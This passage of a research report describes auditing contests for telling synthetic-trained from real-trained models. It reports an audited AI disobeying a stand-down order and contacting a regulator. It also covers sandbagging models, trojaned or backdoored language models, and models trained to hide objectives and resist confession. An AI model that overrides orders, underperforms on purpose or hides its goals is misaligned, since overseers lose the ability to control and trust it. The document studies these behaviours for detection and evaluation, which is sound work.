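Researchers would need to teach a model true facts it doesn't already know, some through human-written documents and some through synthetic ones, to isolate the effect of synthetic origin. Slocum and colleagues taught both their true and their false claims through synthetic documents, so they had no human-written comparison. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* compares models taught false claims with models trained on other material, including assistant conversations and mathematics problems. These controls help show what finetuning does in general, but their training material differs from the false-claim documents in subject and format as well as in truth.

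A suitable experiment could run as follows.

1. Choose 80 real events from after the model's cutoff, and check that the model can't answer questions about them.
2. Collect human-written reports of each event, and have a language model write reports with the same facts and lengths.
3. Train one model on human-written reports of 40 events and synthetic reports of the other 40, all shuffled together. Train a second model with the two sets of events swapped.
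4. In the first model, train a probe on half the events of each kind to predict which kind of report taught them. Test it on the other 40 events.

Every fact is now true, new and equally recent, so a successful probe can't be detecting falsehood or training order. Guessing would get 26 or more of the 40 test events right only about 4% of the time. Repeating the procedure in the second model guards against accidental differences between the two sets of events. If the probe is detecting the source, its classification of each event should reverse when the event's source is reversed.

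The main difficulty would be finding enough text. SDF typically needs 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false claim. New facts that don't contradict what the model already believes may need fewer, but few recent events have even 2,000 independent human-written reports. The researchers might have to repeat both the synthetic and the human-written documents.

### Could a model recognize its own synthetic training data?

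So far, the testers have been people or separate programs. Some alignment researchers also ask whether a model could make the distinction itself. This matters because developers have begun using synthetic documents to shape models' values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of added text about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

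*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post its author labels speculative, warns that the technique may stop working once models understand their own situation well. A model that recognized the training documents as an attempt to shape it might come to distrust its developers.

A critic replied that the model would have to be aware while reading the documents, or be able to recall them later in rich detail, and that becoming aware at the end of training would not be enough. By then, it would also have learned from many other kinds of synthetic text, so it would have little reason to single out the documents about AI. It is also unclear why a model would expect its training data to be of any particular kind.

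The author agreed with the point about awareness and proposed a mechanism that allows for it. In this account, synthetic and real documents leave different representations during general training, but the model does not yet have a settled personality that could reason about them. Later training gives it one, and the model can then use those differences to work out how its developers made it.

The author distinguished these documents from synthetic exercises that improve a model's skills, because the documents make claims about the world and the exercises don't, and the author expects models to care about what is real. The author also suggested that as models gain a more coherent picture of the world, they may come to represent such documents the way Llama 70B now represents egregious claims.

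When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate the training documents, it judged most of them highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. A notice at the top of each document, explaining that it was synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood, weakened only the egregious beliefs. Teaching the model about SDF beforehand had no effect. Evidently, a model can recognize a document as synthetic when asked and still not discount it during training.

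SDF also made it harder for the model to recognize the documents as synthetic. Models trained on the documents rated them as more realistic than the original model did. For the Kansas vote and one other event, the trained models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

In the closest thing to a test of self-recognition, the researchers told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about equally often when told that the information was true, which suggests that they were simply prone to mention that subject. Models trained with the tag and added web pages almost never named it.

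These results count against the worry for current methods, but they don't settle it. The models were trained on the documents after they had become assistants, whereas the proposed mechanism starts in general training. Researchers could test the idea more directly by running the experiment with 80 events during general training, then asking the model, once it had become an assistant, which events it had learned about from model-written reports. If the probe succeeded but the model's answers were no better than guessing, the two kinds of document would have left different representations that the model could not report.

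## Running the test as a contest between teams

Most of the methods described so far are fixed procedures, such as comparing a model's confidence with a threshold or applying a trained probe. In a contest, a team receives the models and decides how to examine them. It can combine several weak clues and change its approach when it finds something unexpected. For example, if one copy of the Roman concrete model quotes a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, the team can drop its planned questions and investigate the name.

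A fixed detector can't adapt in this way, and it may fail on models that differ slightly from the ones used to develop it. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a large competition for programs that detect trojans, also called backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four programs that perfectly separated trojaned language models from clean ones in one round. On a dozen trojaned models whose triggers worked less reliably, the programs' performance varied widely, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing.

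People may notice such a failure and try something else. But a team that is free to look anywhere will also find things that seem suspicious for no good reason. The same people also can't repeat a contest once they know the answers.

### Roles and rules

A contest has three parties: the builders, the testers (the red team), and the referee. The builders train the models and record how they did it. The referee hands the models to the testers, holds the answers, and checks that the builders kept to the rules.

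The published contests concern hidden behavior, not the origin of the training data, so most of their rules carry over to a distinguishing test but their accuracy figures don't. The sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran has the most detailed rules. Testers had to tell the referee if they accidentally learned how a model was trained. The clock started when they received the models, so they could prepare and check their methods beforehand. In the first phase of the final game, they could read the models' activations but not train the models. In the second phase, they could also train them on up to 16 example answers. They were told the correct answers after the practice round but not between the two phases, so that their second set of verdicts would also be blind.

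Two of the game's rules would have to change. The rules barred testers from trying to identify the public model behind each suspect. They also barred testers from comparing suspects with one another, because a real evaluator might have only one. Testers could compare each suspect only with a weaker model they knew to be harmless. In a distinguishing test, both models have the same known starting point, and the whole task is to compare them.

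The referee also has to control hints, which stand for things an auditor might know in practice, such as a single complaint from a user. For the Roman concrete pair, the referee could first reveal the subject of the documents, then the name of the generator, and finally sample documents from both sources.

### Finding the altered twin

Balappanawar and colleagues ran the contest with the most similar format, which had six rounds. In the first round, the testers received pairs of small image classifiers that sort photographs into ten categories. The two models in a pair differed in accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but one had also learned to label any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The testers had to identify that model without knowing about the triangle.

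They tried five main methods:

- **The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** calculates which tiny changes to an image's pixels would push a model toward a chosen wrong answer. The testers accused the model that was easier to fool.
- **Integrated gradients** estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer.
- **Crosscoders** look for features that appear in the activations of only one of the two models.
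- **Random noise** makes images harder to recognize. The testers compared how each model's accuracy fell with the decline in a harmless model they had trained themselves.
- **MELBO** searches for changes to a model's activations that alter its output as much as possible.

| Method | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a hint about trucks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 73% (11 of 15) | not reported |
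| Crosscoders | 60% (9 of 15) | not reported |
| Random noise | 58% | 54% |
| MELBO | 43% | not reported |

FGSM is the only clear success. It was tested on 50 pairs, so its 82% accuracy means 41 correct verdicts, an advantage of 0.64. Random guessing would get at least 11 of 15 pairs right about 6% of the time, and at least 9 right about 30% of the time. The hint that the compromised model's training data contained too many trucks let the testers concentrate on changes that pushed images toward the truck label. A different hint, about the average colors of the training images, left FGSM's accuracy at 82%.

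FGSM had a perfect score but never revealed the red triangle, so the testers knew which model was flawed but not what was wrong with it. They also identified the right model with FGSM in the second round, where the hidden difference was how well each model resisted this kind of pixel change.

#### Language models

The four language model rounds produced findings instead of accuracy rates. In one, the two models differed only in the instructions they received before each conversation, and the testers got the compromised model to reveal its hidden instructions without a hint. In the other three, the testers could inspect the models' weights.

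One of these models had learned to claim that incurable diseases can be cured. The builders had finetuned it but not its twin, so only it contained LoRA layers, the small add-ons described earlier. The testers saw this at once, and anyone who opened the files could tell the models apart without asking a medical question. After a hint to request stories about people with cancer, the testers found that the finetuned model wrote more happy endings, but they never worked out what it had learned.

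In the next round, a model had learned to promote the detergent brand Tide. The testers noticed when they brought up related subjects and it invented companies with Tide-themed names. The last model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Standard benchmarks didn't help, but after a strong hint the testers compared how well the two models predicted book titles and found the gap.

Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that few of the image methods transfer to language models, and that testers of language models need some idea of the subject. This is probably because an image classifier has only ten possible answers, which a program can work through one by one, while a language model can respond to any question. Testers of the Roman concrete pair already know the subject, so they have the kind of hint that helped most here. But both of their models know about concrete, so asking about it won't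 be enough to tell them apart. The medical and detergent models did learn from synthetic questions and answers. The medical model's twin had no finetuning, however, so that test is like telling a finetuned model from its starting point.

### False alarms in the sandbagging game

The table shows how strongly the testers in the sandbagging game believed, at the end of each phase, that each of the five models was underperforming on purpose.

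| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The testers were right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. At the end of the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model they would be confident deploying.

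The most instructive mistake involved Yew, a copy of the harmless reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. Although the testers could compare it with the original, they gave a 95% probability that Yew was sandbagging. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so ordinary failings, such as repeating a command that had already failed, looked deliberate. A test for telling apart models trained on synthetic and real data carries the same risk, because testers who know that one model learned from synthetic data will be looking for oddities in both.

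#### Which methods worked

In the first phase, the testers reached most of their verdicts by trying different prompts and looking for unexpected jumps in a model's score. But prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised the scores of benign models just as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew did. Reading transcripts also misled the testers. An AI agent helping them read argued that Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on a set of science questions was so close to 50% that the model might be aiming for it.

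Linear probes for deception gave better evidence. Their readings were consistently high across many tasks on Cedar, and on no other model. But the testers weren't sure what the probes were detecting, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the testers largely ignored the result. Enough practice on models with known answers might have given them more confidence.

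The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see how much it improved. A large jump suggests that the model already had the ability. The method exposed Cedar and helped to clear Maple, but Baobab remained under suspicion because it also improved by 10 percentage points on the science questions.

It also led the testers to abandon a correct verdict. Oak underperformed only on computer security tasks, and the testers had no time to train it on those. They trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement in its security score, and lowered their confidence in the verdict from 93% to 49%. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on the right task would have raised the score by 35 points. Extra access can therefore hurt a team that runs out of time.

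#### What the rules did to the verdicts

In the practice round, where the models were simpler, the testers had caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the three benign models. Practice therefore made their methods look better than they were.

The stated probabilities may not have been sincere either. To win, the testers had to give every sandbagger at least 90%, so a team that was 75% sure had a reason to report a higher number. Taylor and colleagues think this probably happened. The contest also can't provide a detection rate, because it had only one team and ten models, including those used for practice. After the answers were out, the researchers tried more methods, and some looked promising. But they caution that success with known answers is weak evidence that a blinded team would have succeeded.

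### How much access helps

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which blinded teams investigated a single model that had learned a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Some of the evidence came from inside the model. Szablewski and colleagues note that teams examined sparse autoencoder features, which requires white-box access. The teams' task was harder than choosing between two models, because they had to describe an unknown objective. With only four teams, differences in skill could easily hide the effect of white-box access.

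Sheshadri and colleagues measured that effect by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation with no memory of the last. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors between them, 16 times per model with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behavior. With only ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

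The best tools required no access to the weights. One had a helper model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as raw text, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools gave mixed results. On models trained on synthetic documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One white-box tool, which pushes a model's activations toward honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

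The agent did not always make good use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask for raw text without the helper model, it never did. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best current ones, so a stronger agent would probably use the same tools better.

Some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely discovered this through chat. Another tool made the models write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in the training data presumably had. With this clue, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Testers of the Roman concrete pair could look for similar clues with the nearly empty openings described earlier.

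### A protocol for synthetic and real data

A laboratory could combine these lessons in a contest with 200 pairs: 150 test pairs, 30 identical pairs and 20 positive controls. Ruling out an accuracy of 60% takes about 150 test pairs.

1. **Register the plan.** Before training starts, the referee records the number of pairs, the access and time allowed, the hints, the scoring rule and the margin for any claim that the models are indistinguishable. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of whether models had trained on benchmark questions, followed this practice for nearly all of its experiments with deliberately contaminated models.

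2. **Choose several sources.** The builders might use five generators, with 30 test pairs for each, and keep two of them out of the practice material. The result for unfamiliar generators will still rest on only two examples. The human documents should also come from several kinds of source, or the testers may learn to recognize museum pages. The training recipe should vary between pairs but not within them, since Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

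3. **Train the test pairs.** The builders use new corpora and random seeds for each pair and match everything else, as described earlier.

4. **Add identical pairs.** In most of these, both models learn from real data, using separate corpora from the same kind of source. They show how often the testers mistake ordinary variation for a sign of synthetic data. If the testers raise no false alarm on 30 such pairs, their false-alarm rate is probably below about 10%. A few pairs should be exact copies of one model, because a confident verdict on those points to a fault in the handover or in the testers' reasoning.

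5. **Add positive controls.** In these pairs, the builders leave a known tell in the synthetic documents, such as one invented expert who appears in a fixed share of them. The tell should be obvious in some pairs and faint in others, because a team that finds only obvious tells may miss a subtle one. *CleanScore* also used a control inside each contaminated model: the researchers trained it on 100 randomly chosen benchmark items and compared its results on these with its results on 100 others that it had not seen. They did this because finetuning shifts a model's results in general, often downward.

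6. **Screen the pairs.** The referee checks that both models have the same file format and architecture, which would have exposed the LoRA layers. The referee also tests general ability and chat quality, since a damaged model can be hard to question. Wang and colleagues describe an organism whose makers had trained it to answer only yes or no, and which gave no explanation when asked for one. If one member of a pair is damaged, the builders should retrain both with gentler settings. Rejecting only the pairs in which the synthetic-trained model did badly could remove a real effect of synthetic data.

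7. **Let the testers practice.** They receive labeled pairs that are as difficult as the real ones and include every type of control. This is also the time to automate. The sandbagging testers had 32 hours per model in the first phase, and at that rate the 300 models in the test pairs would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. A practical compromise is for people to study about ten test pairs closely, while programs or AI agents that they have prepared examine all 200.

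8. **Release the models in stages.** The testers start with black-box access through an interface that the referee controls. They then receive output probabilities, and finally the weights. The amount of information about the documents stays the same throughout, since otherwise nobody could separate the effect of a hint from the effect of access. Any further hints come in a separate stage at the end. After each stage, the testers submit verdicts that they can't later change, and they don't learn any answers until the contest is over.

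9. **Ask for two probabilities.** The first is the probability that the pair contains one synthetic-trained and one real-trained model. The second is the probability that A is the synthetic-trained one, assuming that the pair does contain one of each. The first measures false alarms on identical pairs, and the second gives the advantage on test pairs. The referee tells the testers what share of the pairs are identical, because wrong expectations did so much damage in the sandbagging game.

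10. **Require written reasons.** For each pair that people study closely, the testers name the tell, show examples of it, and predict how it should appear in new output from the same model. For the remaining pairs, the program records which features decided the verdict. Before opening the answers, the referee checks the predictions and judges whether each tell could come from the generator or is more likely a flaw in how the builders made the pair. A correct verdict based on a stray LoRA layer would then count as a flaw in the contest instead of a success for the testers.

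11. **Score honesty as well as accuracy.** The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, removes the reason to exaggerate. A tester who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. The referee reports the results separately for each generator, stage and type of pair.

12. **Compare the team with a simpler one.** Auditing games usually measure a tool by how much it improves on an auditor without it, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains. An agent that can only chat with the models would provide this baseline. If several teams take part, the referee should also score their combined verdicts, since Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those of a single team.

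The builders should also train some spare pairs, and the referee should keep the answers to these sealed after the contest. If the testers notice a promising tell only after seeing the other answers, they can write it down as a rule and try it on the spare pairs.

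## What a successful or failed test shows

When a red team picks out the synthetic-trained model in most pairs, the two kinds of model clearly differ. The laboratory can't tell why from the score alone, and it needs to know before it can decide what to do. The difference has five likely causes: a mismatch in how the laboratory built the pairs, general damage from training, narrow training, a pattern from the generator, or a difference in the property the laboratory set out to study.

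### Finding the cause of a tell

The testers' written reasons suggest where to look, but testers can be wrong about why they succeed. A team might cite a recurring name when its verdicts actually depend on the length of the answers. To find the cause, the laboratory changes one thing, retrains, and gives the new models to testers who don't know what changed.

Kissane and colleagues changed one thing at a time in a safety audit where a model learns that it will soon be shut down and gets a chance to prevent it. They first gave the auditor real system prompts and tools, which had helped a great deal in the coding audits, but the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new scenario raised it only to 19.3%, so the scenario was the main problem. They studied transcripts and didn't train any models, but the same approach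 works for training data.

A mismatch is the easiest cause to check, because the laboratory can try to reproduce the tell without synthetic data. Suppose it trains one model on long human-written documents and another on short ones. If testers call the first synthetic and the second real, they have been reacting to length. The laboratory can also change the suspected setting and see whether the tell remains. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did this for LoRA, which most of its model organisms had used. When three models were retrained by adjusting all the weights instead, the traces became slightly stronger, so LoRA was not the cause.

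The follow-up for general damage is to teach the same thing with a gentler training recipe. Wang and colleagues took 80 public organisms, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them with DPO from the same starting model. General knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of the reasoning all improved significantly. The original recipe had caused the damage, and most of it could be avoided while still teaching the hidden rules.

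Merging gives a quicker hint about whether damage caused the tell. When Wang and colleagues moved one model organism's weights back toward the starting model's, its medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered, and its planted bias stayed about as frequent over the first fifth of the way. A laboratory could do the same to both models in a pair. If the tell disappears while both models keep the intended behavior, damage is a plausible cause. This is weak evidence, though, because merging also shrinks any trace of the generator.

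To test for narrow training, the laboratory needs a control made from real data alone. It could train one model on articles from a single engineering journal and another on human-written documents from many sources. If the testers call the first model synthetic, they are detecting narrowness. Suppressing the trace is a poor substitute for this control. *Narrow Finetuning* describes an experiment in which the researchers removed, at each training step, the activation directions that carried the trace. Substantial traces remained in all three models, probably because the documents still shared one subject and the models learned other ways to represent it.

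Three experiments can show that a tell comes from the generator's habits. The laboratory can remove the habit from the synthetic documents, have a different generator write from the same outlines, or add the habit to the human-written documents. The third is the most convincing. If adding an invented expert's name to the human-written documents leads testers to classify models trained on them as synthetic-trained, the name alone is enough to cause that classification.

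The effect of removing a tell is harder to interpret when a corpus has several. If a name and a stock phrase each identify the model, removing only the name may leave the testers' accuracy unchanged, even though they had been relying on the name. Changing the data source can also replace one tell with another. When Wang and colleagues replaced the chat dataset that had taught their organisms to use bulleted lists, the organisms wrote about half as many lines as the starting model. A tester who had learned to look for bullets would have missed the new tell.

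The remaining cause is a difference in the property of interest, such as a stronger belief or a more frequent quirk. Matching how often the models show a behavior may not remove this difference. Szablewski and colleagues matched how often their organisms mentioned submarines in military conversations, but a language model that knew nothing about the quirk could still often guess it from the SDF-trained organisms' ordinary answers. The researchers left these organisms out of their main results and suggest training organisms at several matched strengths in future work. In a distinguishing test, a tell that appears only when the strengths differ would suggest that the property itself is the cause.

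### When a tell matters

In a model organism, a tell matters if it changes the results of the tool being tested. For example, an invented expert's name could distort a test of contrastive decoding but might have no effect on a probe for deception. The laboratory can check this by running the tool on versions of the organism with and without the tell.

Damage to an organism can matter even when it looks unrelated to the tool being tested. After Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 organisms, the logit lens improved most on those whose knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Changes in the quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement. This is a correlation, so the damage may not have caused the lens to do worse, but the result is a good reason to repair a damaged organism before drawing conclusions from it.

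For a hospital that wants to replace its records with synthetic data, gaps in what the model has learned matter more than recognizable habits. A preference for the word "unprecedented" is harmless, and so is an invented doctor's name, as long as it stays out of patient summaries.

An auditor can use any telltale trait that a model got from synthetic data, but signs of damage or narrow training are much weaker evidence of synthetic data, because training on human-written text can produce them too.

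### What a failed test supports

A failed test shows only that these testers, with this access and this budget, did not reliably tell these pairs apart. Changing the testers, access, budget or pairs could each change the result. The confidence interval shows how well these testers might still be able to tell the pairs apart.

Testers can miss a sign of training that is easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning*, an agent investigated three models that other researchers had trained to interpret images, but it could send them only text. Asking such a model to describe an image without providing one often revealed the training, because the starting model usually refused while the trained model often described an image anyway. The agent instead tended to write its own descriptions of images and ask about those, and both models responded similarly. It did better when it asked no questions and used only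 the activation differences between the two models.

A single setting can also make a test miss a tell. Brzozowski and colleagues scored 3.49 out of 5 on their largest model with their default cutoff for rare tokens, a tenth of the top token's probability. When they raised the cutoff to half the top token's probability, the score fell to 1.00, the lowest possible, so a team that had used only the higher cutoff would have found nothing.

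The number of texts a team reads matters most when the telltale signs are rare. The invented expert in the Roman concrete organisms appeared in as few as 3 of 50 recovered texts, depending on the model. At that rate, a team that reads 10 texts has a 54% chance of never seeing the name, compared with 5% for a team that reads 50.

A test's result can depend on whether the red team has access to the starting model. When Szablewski and colleagues gave activation oracles only the Italian-food model organisms, all the training methods looked about equally readable. Comparing each organism with its starting model revealed very large differences between the methods. The methods' rankings also changed for some quirks when the researchers switched from OLMo to Gemma, so a failed test on one base model is weak evidence about another.

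#### What makes a failure more informative

Positive controls matter most. If the testers found a planted name that appeared in 5% of the documents but couldn't tell the test pairs apart, that is evidence that the pairs contained no tells at least as easy to find as the name. The laboratory should also confirm that both models learned the subject, because two models that learned almost nothing would be hard to tell apart regardless of their training data.

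A narrow interval rules out more, provided it is based on the number of independent cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* computes its realism win rate over 90 audits, but these continue only 10 sessions. If results from the same session had a correlation of 0.5, the 90 audits would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. A test also supports a broader claim if it uses varied generators and gives testers stronger access. A failure with full access to the weights is stronger evidence than a failure with only a chat window, as long as the testers had time to use the weights well.

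A better tester can overturn even a strong negative result. In one experiment in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, three Claude models each compared audits of themselves with real transcripts. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, ranked the audit as more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. The same model wrote all the audits, although each target's replies differed. A laboratory that used only Haiku might have concluded that the audits were realistic. For a distinguishing test, the laboratory can give its sealed spare pairs to new testers when better models or methods appear.

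#### Does a failed test show anything?

If testers fail to tell two models apart, that is evidence against a difference between them that the search would probably have found. No number of failures can prove that the models are indistinguishable, because a better tester might still find a difference.

Suppose the chance that a usable tell exists is 50% before the test, and the test reports a tell 5% of the time when there is none. If the test catches 90% of usable tells, a failed test lowers the chance that one exists to about 10%. If it catches only 20%, a failed test lowers the chance to about 46%, which is hardly worth the cost of training the models. The positive controls and the number of pairs show which detection rate is closer to the test's actual rate.

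The limited claim is also enough for some purposes. A laboratory that will use an organism only to evaluate chat-based auditing mainly needs to know whether chat reveals how the organism was made, so it doesn't need to rule out every difference in the weights. An auditor cannot rely on a failed test in the same way, because a developer who expected the audit may have hidden the evidence.

### An invented example with 40 pairs

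The following numbers are invented. A laboratory trains 40 independent pairs of models on Roman concrete, using one generator for all the synthetic documents. It decides in advance to test for success at the one-sided 5% level, and to call the models practically indistinguishable only if it can rule out an accuracy of 60%. The table gives exact binomial intervals.

| Test | Correct | 95% interval for accuracy | Estimated advantage |
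|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 21 of 40 | 36.1% to 68.5% | 0.05 |
| Output probabilities | 38 of 40 | 83.1% to 99.4% | 0.90 |
| Output probabilities, name removed | 26 of 40 | 48.3% to 79.4% | 0.30 |

A team that guesses gets at least 21 of 40 pairs right 44% of the time, so the query-only testers have shown no ability to tell the models apart. But the laboratory cannot call the models indistinguishable, because ruling out 60% accuracy with only 40 pairs would have required a score of 18 or lower. It can report that the testers did no better than chance and that their accuracy could still be as high as about 68%.

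Guessing would produce 38 correct verdicts less than once in a billion attempts. The models differ, and testers who can see output probabilities can use the difference to tell them apart almost every time. The earlier result still holds for testers who can only query the models. The extra access probably explains the improvement if the same team took both tests, but if a different team took the second, it may have been more skilled.

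The testers say they relied on an invented engineer who kept appearing in the recovered text, much like Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The referee can check whether the name appeared in the pairs they got right and was missing from the two they got wrong. Even a perfect match would not rule out some other feature that always accompanies the name. The result also applies only to this generator.

The builders replace the engineer's name with a different name in each document and retrain the models with the same settings. The referee tosses new coins, and the testers get 26 pairs right, 12 fewer than before. If the change had no effect, the probability of such a drop would be at most about 0.002, whichever pairs changed. The name was therefore probably responsible for much of the testers' success. Retraining alone may have made the models harder to tell apart, so the laboratory could check by retraining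 another set with the name left in.

It is unclear whether anything else distinguishes the models. A team that was guessing would get 26 or more right 4% of the time, so a score of 26 narrowly passes the laboratory's one-sided test. The 95% interval includes 50% because it allows for errors in both directions. It also includes 79%, so the laboratory has not shown that the repair worked. If the testers' true accuracy is now 65%, about 70 new pairs would give an 80% chance of showing that they can beat guessing. If they are guessing, the laboratory would need about 150 pairs for the same chance of passing its equivalence test.

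The laboratory's next step depends on why it ran the test. An auditor can use the name as a sign of this generator and should look for it in models of unknown origin. A laboratory building a model organism should rerun its interpretability tools on the repaired models to see whether the name had affected the tools' earlier results. If the aim was to replace scarce real data, the main question remains open after the test on the 40 pairs, because nobody has yet measured how well the models perform on real cases.

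### Repairing data against the test

After removing the name, the laboratory could ask the testers what else they noticed and fix that too. Repeating this may make the synthetic data more realistic, but it may also produce data that fool only these testers.

*Improving Evaluation Realism* describes an automated version of this process for safety audits. The auditor drafts its next message, and a copy of the model under test criticizes whatever looks artificial. The auditor revises the message, and another copy picks the version that looks more like real use. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of criticism raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%. Writing up to eight drafts and choosing the best, without criticism, barely helped. According to the researchers, each criticism identifies a particular flaw to remove, while extra drafts tend to repeat the same flaws.

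The weakness of this method is that the same model criticizes the messages, chooses between them and judges the final transcript, so it might be removing only what it notices. The cross-checks between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 described earlier are reassuring, but two judges are a small sample, and both could miss the same thing.

The same study measured how much selection alone can raise a score. The researchers ran longer audits of Sonnet 4.6 that branched into several versions, and chose the most realistic branch. When they used the same comparisons to choose the branch and to score it, the win rate was 25.8%, against 8.9% for ordinary audits. When they scored it with separate comparisons, the win rate was 17.6%, and about half of the apparent improvement disappeared. For Opus 4.8, using separate comparisons lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits, so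 the apparent improvement had been almost entirely luck.

A repair can also improve one measure without improving another. Placing the target inside real coding software raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but did not reduce how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. Kissane and colleagues tried to reduce such remarks by telling an auditor to go back and rewrite its message whenever the target voiced suspicion. The final transcripts contained fewer of them, but the researchers abandoned the approach. A procedure like this could succeed just by keeping the attempts in which a suspicious model happened to say nothing. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a laboratory could raise their quality scores without making an organism more realistic.

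#### What repairs can cost

Making synthetic data more realistic may remove the content that the data were meant to provide. In one audit of GPT-5.5, the model monitored emissions at a power station. In the original version, it found serious violations, was ordered to stand down, and later disobeyed the order by sending a second alert to the regulator. In the more realistic version, emissions never exceeded the legal limit and nobody told the model to stand down. It sent one alert and referred the remaining question to management. This better behavior is hard to interpret because the situation that had provoked the drastic action never arose.

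Across all the audits of GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the auditor followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Realism still improved in the audits where the auditor followed its instructions closely, so drifting off the subject does not explain all of the gains. A laboratory repairing synthetic documents should also check whether they have drifted off the subject. If it removes every confident statement about oven temperatures because they sound artificial, a model trained on the documents may no longer learn the belief.

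Repairs can also introduce new tells. Deleting an invented expert may leave quotations with no speaker, and replacing every expert with "a researcher" creates a new repeated phrase.

#### Held-out testers

The best check uses two groups of testers. The first, the development testers, examines early pairs of models and explains how it told them apart. The laboratory then repairs the data and trains new pairs from fresh corpora. A second group, which has not seen the earlier pairs or the list of repairs, tries to tell the new models apart. The groups should use different methods and, if they include AI agents, different underlying models. Otherwise they may miss the same differences.

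The held-out testers also need to see some unrepaired pairs, mixed in without labels. Otherwise, a low score on the repaired pairs could mean only that the testers are weak. If they score 90% on the unrepaired pairs and 55% on the repaired ones, the repairs have removed something that testers outside the development group could use. If they score 90% on both while the development testers have fallen to chance, the laboratory has fitted its data to the development testers.

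The held-out group of testers can serve this purpose only once for each series of repairs. When the laboratory uses the group's explanations to change the data again, the group becomes part of the development process, and the next version needs new testers.
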